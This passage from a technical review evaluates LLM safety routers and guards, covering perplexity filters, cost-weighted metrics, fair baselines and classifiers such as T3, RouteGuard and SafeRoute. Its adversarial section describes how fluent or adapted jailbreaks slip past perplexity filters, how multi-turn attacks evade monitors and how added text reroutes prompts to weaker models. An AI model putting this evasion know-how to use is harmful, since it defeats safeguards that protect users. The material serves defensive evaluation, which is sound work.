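With these error weights, a precision of 4.5% is acceptable, because offering support to about 21 people who don't need it is less bad than missing one person who does. The perplexity router's total weighted error is 3.6 times that of using no router. It would be worth using only if a missed crisis were at least 245 times as bad as an unnecessary offer. This calculation assumes that crisis messages are as easy to detect as the unfamiliar texts in the experiment, which nobody has tested.

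### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC averages a detector's performance over every threshold, but a deployed router uses only a few. Ferrer and colleagues advise against using AUROC for systems that must make a decision. They also reject measures such as FPR95, which set the threshold on the test data, because an operator cannot do this in practice. They recommend dividing the system's expected cost, computed from a full table of costs, by that of the best system that ignores its input. The last column of the table above shows this ratio.

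A detector with a high AUROC can still miss nearly all attacks at a given threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that compares a model's internal activations with stored examples. On Llama 3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of suffix attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, because nearly all the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top 5% of them. On Llama 2, the same detector caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't help an operator choose between those two.

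When a router chooses among several behaviours, AUROC also doesn't measure which wrong behaviour a misrouted prompt gets. A score could separate crisis messages from ordinary ones perfectly, and the router could still refuse every crisis message.

### Moving a threshold and separating cases better

When a router catches more harmful requests after a change, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, F the share of safe requests it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

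d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability, d′, measures how well the model separates safe requests from unsafe ones. The criterion, c, measures its reluctance to refuse. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2. A stricter threshold for refusal could lower those rates to 50% and 2.3%, and d′ would still be 2. A model with a d′ of 3 could refuse 84% of unsafe requests and only 2.3% of safe ones.

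*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, published in November 2026, applied these measures to 13 models. The researchers wrote eight families of system prompt, each stressing a different priority, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity and three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts. For this analysis, ten models responded to the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The other three, all frontier models, responded to only 28 to 30 requests because of the expense. An AI judge labelled what each model had done, based only on the responses.

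The table shows partial η², which compares the variation linked to each factor with the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability | Effect on criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

System prompts mostly changed how readily models refused. The criterion fell for all 13 models, from an average of 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering to 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal. At a discriminability (d′) of 2.4, which is about average, that change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The choice of model had by far the largest effect on discriminability.

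The effect on the criterion was also larger when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, so the unequal samples probably do not explain the result. The labels are less certain, because one human rater agreed with the automated labels on 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models. The analysis also counts safe completions and clarifying questions as failures to refuse, which understates how well some models recognise danger.

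The study varied system prompts rather than a router's thresholds, but the distinction applies to both. Moving a perplexity threshold changes how many prompts the router flags, but not how it ranks them. In the earlier example, harmful prompts scored 0.2 bits per token higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 bit, so d′ is only 0.2. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 1.7% of harmful ones. The operator would need a different score to catch many more harmful prompts without flagging more harmless ones.

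### Choosing a fair baseline

A router should also be compared with a simple alternative, such as sending every prompt to the same model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that how that model is chosen can determine whether the router appears to work. A researcher who picks the model that happened to do best on the test results gives the baseline the benefit of hindsight, which an operator choosing from past data doesn't have.

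Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20% of past requests and model B to 25%, so the operator picks A. On a new category of request, A's rate is 30% and B's is 15%. A router with a rate of 27% on these new requests is 3 percentage points better than A but 12 points worse than B, which the operator had no reason to choose. Choosing A without hindsight leads to a rate 15 points higher than choosing B would have.

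Bhatti and Vaddina measured this effect using 393 requests from the HELM Safety benchmark and published results for 44 models. They trained routers to predict from a request's wording which model was least likely to give a harmful answer. When they split the requests at random, so that every category appeared in both the training and test data, hindsight lowered the baseline's rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3 percentage points. When they held whole categories out of training, hindsight lowered it by 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points.

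The next table shows average rates of harmful answers on held-out categories, from a separate run.

| Models to choose from | Fixed model chosen with hindsight | Fixed model chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks worse than the first baseline and slightly better than the second, but its median advantage over the second was zero. In 82% to 91% of tests, it sent every held-out request to the same model the second baseline used. Almost all of its average gain came from sometimes picking a better single model for all requests, rather than from matching models to individual requests.

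Random splits also exaggerated the router's ability to predict harm. Its AUROC was 0.856 with random splits and 0.651 with held-out categories, because random splits let it learn which categories were dangerous for which models. That knowledge is useful if a service's traffic stays the same, and the router beat even the hindsight baseline on average. But safety routers are partly meant for dangers that their builders did not anticipate.

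The size of the effect is uncertain. It was large on only one of seven safety datasets, and on three it passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. It also depended on the judges. With all 44 models, the advantage of hindsight was 0.113 when either of two AI judges could mark an answer as harmful, but 0.012 with one judge alone. The experiments tested trained routers that choose among models, not likelihood routers that choose among safety behaviours, but choosing a baseline with hindsight is a problem for any router.

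The safest fixed model may also be a poor choice for ordinary users. In the 44-model pool, the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A baseline that applies one safeguard to everyone should therefore be scored on its false alarms using the same table of penalties as the router.

### A checklist for a likelihood router

The tests below follow from the evidence above and from the weaknesses of perplexity. No published evaluation of a likelihood router covers all of them.

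1. Hold out whole categories. Choose thresholds without any biology prompts, for example, and then test on biology. Repeat this for each kind of danger, and report the results beside those from a random split.

2. Hold out languages and formats, and report false alarms separately for code, pasted logs, short messages and long documents. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. It averaged its score over all tokens, as perplexity does.

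3. Test matched harmful and harmless prompts that share most of their words, and check the pairs for accidental clues. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a classifier that only looked at which words appeared reached an AUROC of 0.97 on robot instructions with implied harm, because the harmful and harmless versions used different vocabulary.

4. Compare the router with one fixed safeguard for everyone. Choose that safeguard on the calibration data, and count how often the router makes a different choice. If it rarely does, the operator could probably remove it.

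5. Replace the likelihood score with the number of tokens, and calibrate thresholds in the same way. If length alone performs as well, perplexity has added nothing. Ferrer and colleagues describe a similar check for speech data, in which researchers train a classifier on only the silent parts of recordings. If it beats chance, the recording conditions are giving away the answer.

6. Read the replies as well as the routing labels. *Risk and Refusal* cautions that a reply can acknowledge someone's distress and still give inaccurate resources or recommend a disproportionate response. A table of confusions would count that prompt as correctly routed.

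## Testing the router against people who shape their prompts

Calibration assumes that future prompts will resemble the labelled sample. An adaptive attacker, someone who knows or can probe the defence, writes prompts that break this assumption. Fluent attacks have repeatedly passed perplexity filters, so the operator of a likelihood-based router should expect some to get through and plan to limit the harm they do.

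### What an attacker wants and can see

Some attackers want to avoid strict handling, so that a request for ransomware gets an ordinary answer. Others want to reach a weaker model with looser safeguards. A third group wants to send other people's harmless prompts to slow or expensive handling, to raise the operator's costs or make the service worse. This third group needs a way to add text to someone else's prompt, for example through compromised software between the user and the service.

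A single perplexity threshold cannot protect against all of these. Lowering it makes strict handling harder to avoid but easier to trigger in other people's conversations.

The attacker's chances also depend on what they can see.

| What the attacker sees | What each attempt tells them | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reply | Whether the reply was useful | Limit attempts and look for repeated variations |
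| The route taken | Which side of the threshold the prompt fell on | The same, with less time to react |
| The score | Whether a change brought the prompt closer to the threshold | Stop returning the score |
| The reference model | The score of any text, computed privately | Little until the finished prompt arrives |

Many services reveal the route. ChatGPT names the active model if asked, according to the statement Willison reproduced. When a developer turns on automatic fallback for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic marks the response to show what happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would also give developers a reason when it flags a request, as part of making its hidden safeguard visible. Hiding the route would give attackers less information, but honest users would not know why their answers had changed.

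Operators should probably assume that attackers can compute the score too. Alon and Kamfonas scored prompts with GPT-2, which anyone can download. A private reference model would help only partly, because attacks built against one model often work on others.

### Why a single score is a weak barrier

To get past a perplexity filter, an attacker's prompt must have low perplexity under the reference model and still obtain the forbidden help. The attacker can lower the prompt's perplexity without making the request any less harmful.

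A rough calculation shows how many dangerous prompts the filter could let through. Suppose ordinary prompts have an entropy of 4 bits per token. There are then about 2⁸⁰ typical prompts of 20 tokens, and a threshold that accepts ordinary traffic must accept nearly all of them. Even if only one in a trillion were dangerous, about a trillion dangerous prompts would pass, and an attacker needs only one.

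By contrast, if a score measured harm perfectly, a prompt could pass only by ceasing to be harmful. Real harm classifiers are far from perfect, but getting past one can still force an attacker to give up some of what they wanted.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested defences on a task where an output was unsafe only if it contained the word "purple". Because this definition is unambiguous, any failure came from how a defence enforced it. They first trained three language models to avoid the word, then added defences such as a perplexity filter. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the system.

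Perplexity perfectly separated natural prompts from prompts with unadapted attack strings, and the defended systems avoided the word every time on both kinds of prompt. Once the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, the systems avoided the word in only 0.0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of cases, depending on the model. Nearly all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt.

Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped the adapted attack. That goes slightly too far, since a rule against unusually low perplexity could have flagged many of these prompts. But an attacker who knew about the rule could aim for ordinary perplexity instead. They also scored whole prompts, so the experiment does not show how well a windowed filter would have worked.

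### How much harder the filter makes an attack

Defenders can reply that a filter is useful if it makes attacks require a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues propose judging an attacker by how much computation it can use, and gave theirs 513,000 model evaluations. They regard protection against someone who knows every detail of the system as an aspiration, because operators can keep important parts secret.

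Their experiments gave this argument some support. When they required the attack software to keep perplexity low as well, its success rate fell quickly. At the strictest setting before the attack became ineffective, almost all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Changing the length of the attack string raised that share to at most 32%.

Even a filter that only 20% of attempts get past gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Passing the filter does not guarantee a harmful answer, and an operator might notice the failed attempts. But a defence should be judged on how well it works against all the attempts an attacker can make, as well as against each one.

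Later attacks worked better under the constraint. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) adapted five existing attacks to a windowed filter. The filter measured how common each pair of neighbouring tokens was in a large text collection, and it accepted 99.9% of ordinary text. Across ten models, the strongest attack's average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%.

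They also compared filters on 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with either the token-pair filter or one that used the model's own perplexity. Compared with no filter, the attack typically needed about 1.5 times as much computing against the token-pair filter and seven times as much against the perplexity filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the perplexity filter creates a false sense of security, because successful attacks take more computing to find but are no rarer than with the token-pair filter. Jain and colleagues consider the extra computing a benefit. A sevenfold increase could stop someone with a small, fixed budget, but it would not stop a well-funded group, and it does not affect someone who writes a fluent jailbreak by hand.

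A stricter threshold gives more protection. When the threshold accepted only 95% of ordinary text, the strongest attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time on Llama 2 7B. However, attacks built to pass such thresholds still succeeded against most of the other models tested.

Stricter limits also affect honest users unevenly. Even at the 99.9% setting, the token-pair filter rejected 69% of harmful test requests translated into Finnish, 52% of those in Polish and 38% of those in French, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese. These are not false-alarm rates, because all the requests were harmful. But none contained an attack string, and the translations had the same content as the English versions, so the filter was reacting to the language.

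### Harm spread over several turns

An attacker can also split a harmful request across several messages that each look acceptable alone. A router that scores each message separately cannot account for the connection between them.

The August 2026 audit *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a monitor designed for this problem on 6,000 four-turn conversations with six models. After each turn, the monitor scored how harmful the conversation seemed, rather than its perplexity, and added the evidence to a running total. It used a keyword scorer for half the conversations and a language model for the rest.

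| Outcome | Conversations | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 2,526 | 306 | 12.1% |
| Clean (no jailbreak) | 3,474 | 523 | 15.1% |

The monitor thus flagged clean conversations slightly more often than successful jailbreaks. Its flag rates were also a poor guide to which models gave harmful answers most often. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers in 75.7% of conversations, and the monitor flagged 12.7% of them. For Gemma 4, the figures were 21.0% and 26.8%. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 of the audit's single-message jailbreaks, so a test using only single messages would have missed its weakness.

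The 15.1% is probably not a false-alarm rate for ordinary users. The audit describes the conversations as attacks, which suggests that the "clean" ones were mostly failed attempts. An alarm during a failed attack may be correct, but this method would count it as a mistake even if it stopped the attack in time. The 12.1% is more informative, although the audit does not report the two scorers separately, so either could have caused most of the misses.

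The attackers had not adapted their prompts to the monitor. Perplexity would probably do no better on these conversations, because the individual messages were polite and fluent, but the audit did not test perplexity on multi-turn attacks.

### Attacks on the routing decision

Attackers can also target the router. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four routers that send difficult questions to GPT-4o and easier ones to Mixtral, a cheaper model with weaker safeguards. They set each router to send half of the unmodified prompts to each model, then added text designed to change which model the router chose.

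An attacker trying to raise costs redirected 86% to 99% of easier mathematics questions to GPT-4o when they could see the router's score, and 41% to 90% when they could not. The second range may still overstate what an outsider could do, because the researchers built that attack from example questions they had chosen using the same four routers.

The next table shows the most successful attack on each router when the aim was to send 250 harmful prompts to the weaker model.

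| Type of router | Sent to weaker model, before → after | Harmful replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 50% → 61% | 45% → 52% |
| Matrix factorisation | 50% → 96% | 43% → 73% |
| Similarity to past questions | 50% → 73% | 45% → 59% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 50% → 67% | 40% → 51% |

Much of the danger existed before anyone manipulated the routers. GPT-4o alone gave harmful replies to 10% of these prompts, and Mixtral alone to 76%. When unattacked routers divided the prompts between the two models, the rate was more than 40%. If Mixtral had been as well guarded as GPT-4o, an attacker would have gained very little by getting prompts sent to it.

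A perplexity filter made unreadable additions less successful but caught none of the readable ones. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold at 223.59, which they describe as the highest value among their ordinary prompts. On the largest test set, which had equal numbers of attacks and ordinary questions, the filter's accuracy against readable additions was 43%. Since it caught no attacks, it must have wrongly flagged about 14% of the ordinary questions. A majority vote among the four routers did not help, because the same added text worked on most of them.

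RerouteGuard, the researchers' own defence, is a small trained classifier that checks prompts before they reach the router. It compares each prompt with four ordinary ones and predicts whether the two in each pair are of the same kind. It blocks the prompt if more than half of the comparisons suggest manipulation. It detected over 99% of the attacks and took about 0.009 seconds per prompt. The paper gives its average false-positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On a separate set of difficult but genuine questions, it was 96% accurate.

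The defence was less reliable against attackers who adapted to it. Those who could see only its score had no success, but those with full access to its internals succeeded between 26% and 32% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test an adaptive version of the readable attack. They trained RerouteGuard on examples from the same three attack methods they tested it on, so its near-perfect detection may not extend to new methods. The tests of the defence covered only attempts to raise costs, not attempts to send harmful requests to the weaker model.

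### Limiting the damage

Because some attacks will get through, the harm from a wrong route matters as much as how often it happens. A router needs a safe default for prompts it cannot classify confidently. Anthropic sends many flagged Fable requests to a less capable model, so most users flagged by mistake can still get an answer, though it may be worse. Anyone who can trigger this default in other people's conversations can lower the quality of the service. RerouteGuard blocks suspicious prompts. If an attacker has tampered with an innocent person's question, blocking it saves money but leaves that person without an answer.

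Safeguards should also remain active whichever model receives the prompt. This limits what an attacker can gain by changing the route, but the operator must pay for checks on all traffic, including prompts the router classifies as harmless. Signals from outside the prompt may also help. Anthropic uses account trust signals with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, partly to reduce false positives. Rewording a prompt does not change an account's history, but new users have little history and might face stricter treatment.

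Checking the response can reveal harm that the prompt conceals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for the prompt and another that checks the response as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the question. They therefore tested classifiers that check the question and answer together to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

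| System | Computing cost, relative to separate checks | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Joint check | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small joint check, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Check of the model's activations, then a joint check | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The system that used the least computing sent about 5.5% of all requests to its second check and refused 0.05% of all requests. A false alarm at the first stage usually leads to a little more computing rather than a refusal, so the operator can set a more sensitive threshold.

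The vulnerability rates are uncertain because they come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, and the conditions varied between tests. If the joint check had been no better than separate checks, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in five. Specialists working outside the main testing programme also broke the third system with a method that worked across questions, although this required substantial effort and automated tools.

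Disguising an answer can make it less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49.0% under two attacks that disguised both questions and answers. Response checks that force attackers to use such disguises can therefore reduce harm even when they fail to detect a disguised answer.

The accuracy of a response check depends on how it defines harm. One published harm classifier rejected 64% of answers to ordinary reading questions when Kim and colleagues used it as a filter. Response checks can also delay the reply, and an operator who checks only complete answers cannot show the text as the model writes it.

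Operators should repeat adaptive tests whenever they change a model, a threshold or a safeguard. This takes a lot of work. Cunningham and colleagues' final system went through about 1,736 hours of human testing and 198,000 attempts. Smaller teams can start with the audit's recommendations, which include writing down the defence's assumptions, trying at least one multi-turn attack and checking whether the defence makes any model less safe.

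Some defences make harmful answers more common. In the audit, Phi-4 gave harmful answers to 24% of single-message attacks when it had no defence, and to 38% when it had a defence that makes random character changes to copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote on the results.

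## Routing by trained classifiers, embeddings and the model's own assessment

Besides likelihood, a builder can route prompts using their closeness to known safe prompts, a classifier trained on labelled prompts, a guard model's confidence in its verdict, or the responding model's own assessment of the conversation. Closeness to safe prompts is the most similar to likelihood routing, because it also flags unfamiliar inputs and needs no harmful examples.

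### Distance from known safe prompts

An embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use this to build a detector called T3, which keeps the idea of flagging unfamiliar inputs but drops likelihood. It works in four steps:

1. Three embedding models convert a collection of safe prompts, and the prompts to be checked, into vectors.
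2. For each checked prompt, T3 computes four nearest-neighbour statistics per embedding model. Two measure whether the prompt falls inside the neighbourhoods of safe prompts. The other two measure whether safe prompts fall inside the neighbourhood of the checked prompt.
3. A simple statistical model learns the normal range of these twelve numbers from safe prompts alone.
4. Prompts outside that range get a high anomaly score.

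The main experiments used about 40,000 safe prompts, but 1,000 were enough to reach an AUROC of roughly 0.9. Checking a batch of 8 to 64 finished texts took 60 to 156 milliseconds on a fast GPU, much less time than large guard models took.

The paper's headline result is that T3 had an FPR95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, against 75.2% for "the best baseline", a small trained guard called DuoGuard. But the guard PolyGuard, at 53.2%, and the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API, at 51.7%, both did better than DuoGuard in the paper's results. T3 still has a large lead over them on OffensEval, but its lead is much smaller on one hate-speech dataset. There the paper compares T3's 3.5% with DuoGuard's 61.7%, while Perspective had 10.7%. On a collection of online comments, Perspective did better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

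It is also unclear what these percentages measure. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the rate of false alarms on safe prompts, but their figures fit the rate of missed harmful prompts. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The 2.0% is therefore probably the share of offensive posts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of safe prompts. At that threshold, if 500 prompts in a million needed special handling, about 1% of T3's flags would be correct.

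### Whether T3 detects harm or the dataset

In the OffensEval test, the safe prompts were instructions written for AI assistants, and the harmful texts were social media posts. A detector could separate the two by format without recognising offensive content. The test did not include harmless social media posts, which would have shown how much of the result came from format.

The table shows results for the version of T3 with the best OffensEval score, beside DuoGuard's.

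| Harmful texts | Safe texts | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR95 | DuoGuard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval posts | General instructions | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.827 |
| AdvBench requests | General instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.824 |
| WildGuardMix prompts, human-labelled | General instructions | 0.888 | 36.6% | 0.737 |
| BeaverTails prompts | General instructions | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.853 |
| XSTest prompts | General instructions | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.842 |
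| OR-Bench toxic prompts | OR-Bench safe prompts | 0.934 | 25.2% | 0.931 |

T3 did best on social media posts and was close to guessing on XSTest, whose harmful prompts look much like harmless ones. DuoGuard, which was trained on labelled examples of harm, had performance that varied much less across the datasets. This pattern would arise if T3 partly detected where a text comes from, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

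WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues took only the harmful half and used their general instructions as the safe half. Comparing the harmful prompts with WildGuardMix's own harmless ones could have been a stricter test, because it would have removed much of the difference in source. The researchers also counted harmless requests as harmful if they were written in an adversarial style, so T3's AUROC of 0.888 partly measures how well it detects the style of a jailbreak.

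The OR-Bench result is fairer because both halves come from the same benchmark. T3 and DuoGuard scored almost the same on it, although T3 had been trained on 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate preferred from rejected replies in a dataset of human preferences, and no method did much better than chance. They attribute this to toxic material in the preferred replies, and conclude that T3 works only if the examples it is trained on as safe are actually safe.

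T3 may also work less well on live traffic, because two of its four statistics depend on the other prompts being checked. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two, FPR95 on four test sets rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. In the experiments, a harmful post was checked alongside many others from the same dataset, so its neighbourhood was small and contained few safe prompts. On a real service, a harmful prompt would arrive among mostly ordinary ones.

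Suppose T3 checks n prompts together and only one is harmful. By definition, that prompt's neighbourhood extends to its k-th nearest ordinary prompt, however far away that is, so on average it contains a share k/n of all ordinary prompts. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the expected share for a safe prompt is also k/n. The two statistics that improved T3's results so much would therefore not distinguish a single harmful prompt from a safe one. This is an inference from the formulas, but it suggests that 21% to 35% is a better guide to T3's performance on rare dangers than 2%.

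The choice of embedding model matters too. In a separate comparison with larger embedding models, the same version of T3 had an FPR95 of about 40% on OffensEval.

Ganguly and colleagues justify the method by arguing that attacks must deviate from natural language to work. This is wrong about wording, since fluent jailbreaks easily pass perplexity filters. It could still be true of meaning, because a fluent request for ransomware may be far from the topics in a collection of safe prompts. They tested this on 46 jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions, and T3 apparently missed only two. With so few prompts, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The safe prompts again came from another dataset, so T3 may have recognised the jailbreaks by their shared style.

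Like perplexity, T3 gives only one score, so it cannot choose among several safety behaviours. For example, T3 will treat crisis messages as ordinary if the operator includes them in the safe collection, and may flag them together with attacks if the operator leaves them out.

### Classifiers trained on kinds of danger

A trained classifier can learn the distinctions that a router needs if someone has labelled them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, which has five expert guards for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router model reads the conversation and lists the experts that should check it, such as "agent, cyber". An empty list means that the conversation is safe. Otherwise, each chosen expert names the violations it finds, and the system combines their answers.

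Mo and colleagues built a dataset of 32,460 conversations from nine sources, with 15 categories of harm. They accepted a label if three language models agreed on it, and people decided the other 12,327 cases. They kept two sources out of training to test how well the system generalises.

Mo and colleagues' main measure is micro category F1, which is F1 pooled over all category labels on unsafe conversations. The table compares it with F1 for detecting that a conversation is unsafe. They fine-tuned all the single guards on the same training data.

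| System | Category F1, familiar sources | Category F1, held-out sources | Unsafe F1, familiar sources | Unsafe F1, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 71.9 | 53.1 | 91.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 71.8 | 23.1 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.4 | 46.4 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 71.1 | 44.3 | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour router, same experts | 55.4 | 19.3 | 71.5 | 29.5 |

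RouteGuard beat the best single guard by less than 0.1 points on familiar sources and by 6.7 points on held-out sources. Llama Guard detected unsafe conversations from the held-out sources equally well. RouteGuard's advantage was in identifying the kind of harm, which helps a router choose between, say, a cybersecurity safeguard and a self-harm safeguard.

The router in the last row of the table selected from the same five experts by similarity, using the nearest labelled examples. Its category F1 was about a third as high on new sources as on familiar ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of embeddings from every other design difference, but it shows that good experts cannot make up for a router that fails to select them.

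Using specialised experts helped more with some dangers than others. Mo and colleagues compared small experts with a single guard of the same size. For agent safety, the experts' average category F1 was 94.4 and the single guard's was 80.6. For social risks, the scores were 70.7 and 68.9. The single guard did slightly better on non-violent misconduct. An operator can add an expert for a new danger without retraining the old ones, but must retrain the router on a sample from every domain.

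RouteGuard's categories do not determine which safety behaviour a prompt needs. A novelist, a nurse and a person in crisis could all write about self-harm, so the operator would need a further rule or classifier to decide how to respond to each. Letting the router skip the experts is also risky, because no expert can correct it if it wrongly classifies a conversation as safe. The tests on held-out sources covered new styles of data, but not wholly new dangers or languages.

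Anthropic runs a small, dedicated crisis-support classifier on active Claude.ai conversations to detect when a user might benefit from further resources. It flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Flagging fiction would be a serious mistake if it led to a refusal, but showing a link to help is much less of a burden on the user.

### Combining safety instructions by risk

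A router can combine several safeguards instead of choosing one. In *HiRoute*, a small classifier uses the responding model's internal activations to estimate whether a prompt is risky and how strongly it involves cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. If the prompt does not seem safe enough, the system adds a shared safety prompt and a weighted mixture of four risk-specific ones, all of which are learned vectors rather than readable sentences.

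The system divides each risk score by the sum of all four, so scores of 0.6 for cybercrime, 0.3 for privacy and 0.05 for each of the other two categories become weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. Scores of 0.06, 0.03, 0.005 and 0.005 produce the same weights. A risky prompt outside the four categories therefore gets a mixture of the four specialised prompts, just as DEMix has to assign unfamiliar text to its existing experts.

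The shared prompt provides protection in such cases. The table shows results for Mistral 7B, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. An AI judge scored how helpful the safe replies were, for example whether they explained risks or suggested lawful alternatives.

| Safety prompts added to risky requests | Safe replies | Helpfulness of safe replies (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Four risk prompts, equal weights | 65.2% | 7.1 |
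| Four risk prompts, weights chosen by the router | 69.8% | 7.4 |
| Router-weighted risk prompts and the shared prompt | 93.2% | 7.4 |

Most of the safety gain came from the shared prompt, which did not depend on the type of risk. It added 23.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 from choosing the weights. Identifying the type of risk mainly made the replies more helpful. With a shared prompt alone, 91.5% of replies were safe, but their helpfulness was only 5.3.

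Results also depended on when the system added a safety prompt. The full system wrongly refused 2.5% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, compared with 40.5% for a competing method that was nearly as safe. Raising the threshold for treating a prompt as safe from 0.50 to 0.95 increased safe replies on one set of jailbreaks from 82% to 95%, but reduced accuracy on mathematics questions from 50.5% to 48% because more ordinary prompts received safety instructions.

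This design needs access to the responding model's activations, so an operator using a proprietary service could not build it. It also relies on the classifier, which recognised only 80% to 89% of risky prompts in held-out tests, depending on the model. The robustness test reused attack strings built against the unprotected models and did not include an attacker who adapted to the router.

### Using what the operator knows about the user

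A classifier can use information outside the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained a guard, Safety Sentry, to choose between executing an agent's action, asking the user and refusing. It takes as input the user's task, the agent's earlier actions and sometimes a note about the user's preferences. The note might record that the user wants to approve every permanent change, or that they have already approved a routine one.

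To test whether the guard used these notes, Chen and colleagues compared pairs of cases that had the same action but in which adding a note changed the correct decision. Safety Sentry was 88.4% accurate without the notes and 87.0% accurate with them. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained for the task, fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 69 pairs, which would make Safety Sentry's drop a single case, but the gap between the two models is much larger.

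When Chen and colleagues retrained the guard without any examples that included notes, its accuracy on cases with notes fell from 87.5% to 74.3%, while its accuracy on other cases fell by less than two percentage points. A perplexity score could also include the note as context, but it would measure how predictable the action was after the note, not whether the user had permitted it.

Safety Sentry's corpus contains 9,203 actions. Two language models labelled each one, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Because the guard writes out its reasoning before deciding, it took 1.57 seconds per action, compared with 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard 3 8B and 3.75 seconds for the agent itself. That delay may be acceptable before an agent deletes a file, but less so before every chat reply.

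### Confidence in a guard's verdict

Many services already run a guard model, and its confidence can help decide which cases deserve a closer look. The usual measure is the entropy of the verdict. If the guard gives a probability q that a prompt is harmful, then

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. A cut-off of 0.5 bits sends a case to a larger guard when q is between about 0.11 and 0.89.

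*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows why a larger guard could help. On one test set, the small version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.670 and the large version 0.709. A perfect router that used the large guard only when it was right and the small one was wrong would reach 0.815, and would send the large guard 5.3% of cases. This router would do better than the large guard alone because the small guard is sometimes right when the large one is wrong.

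Entropy is a poor way to find that 5.3%. A small guard can be wrong with very low entropy, for instance by giving a probability of 0.98 that a question about hiding a body in a video game is harmful. It can also have high entropy on a prompt that the larger guard would get wrong too, so escalating would not correct the error.

SafeRoute instead trains a small network to predict when only the large guard will be right. The network takes the small guard's final internal representation as input, so it adds little computation. The training labels come from running both guards on prompts whose correct labels are known. The next table shows each method's F1 score for identifying the cases worth escalating.

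| Test set | Verdict entropy | Learned router |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.32 | 0.50 |
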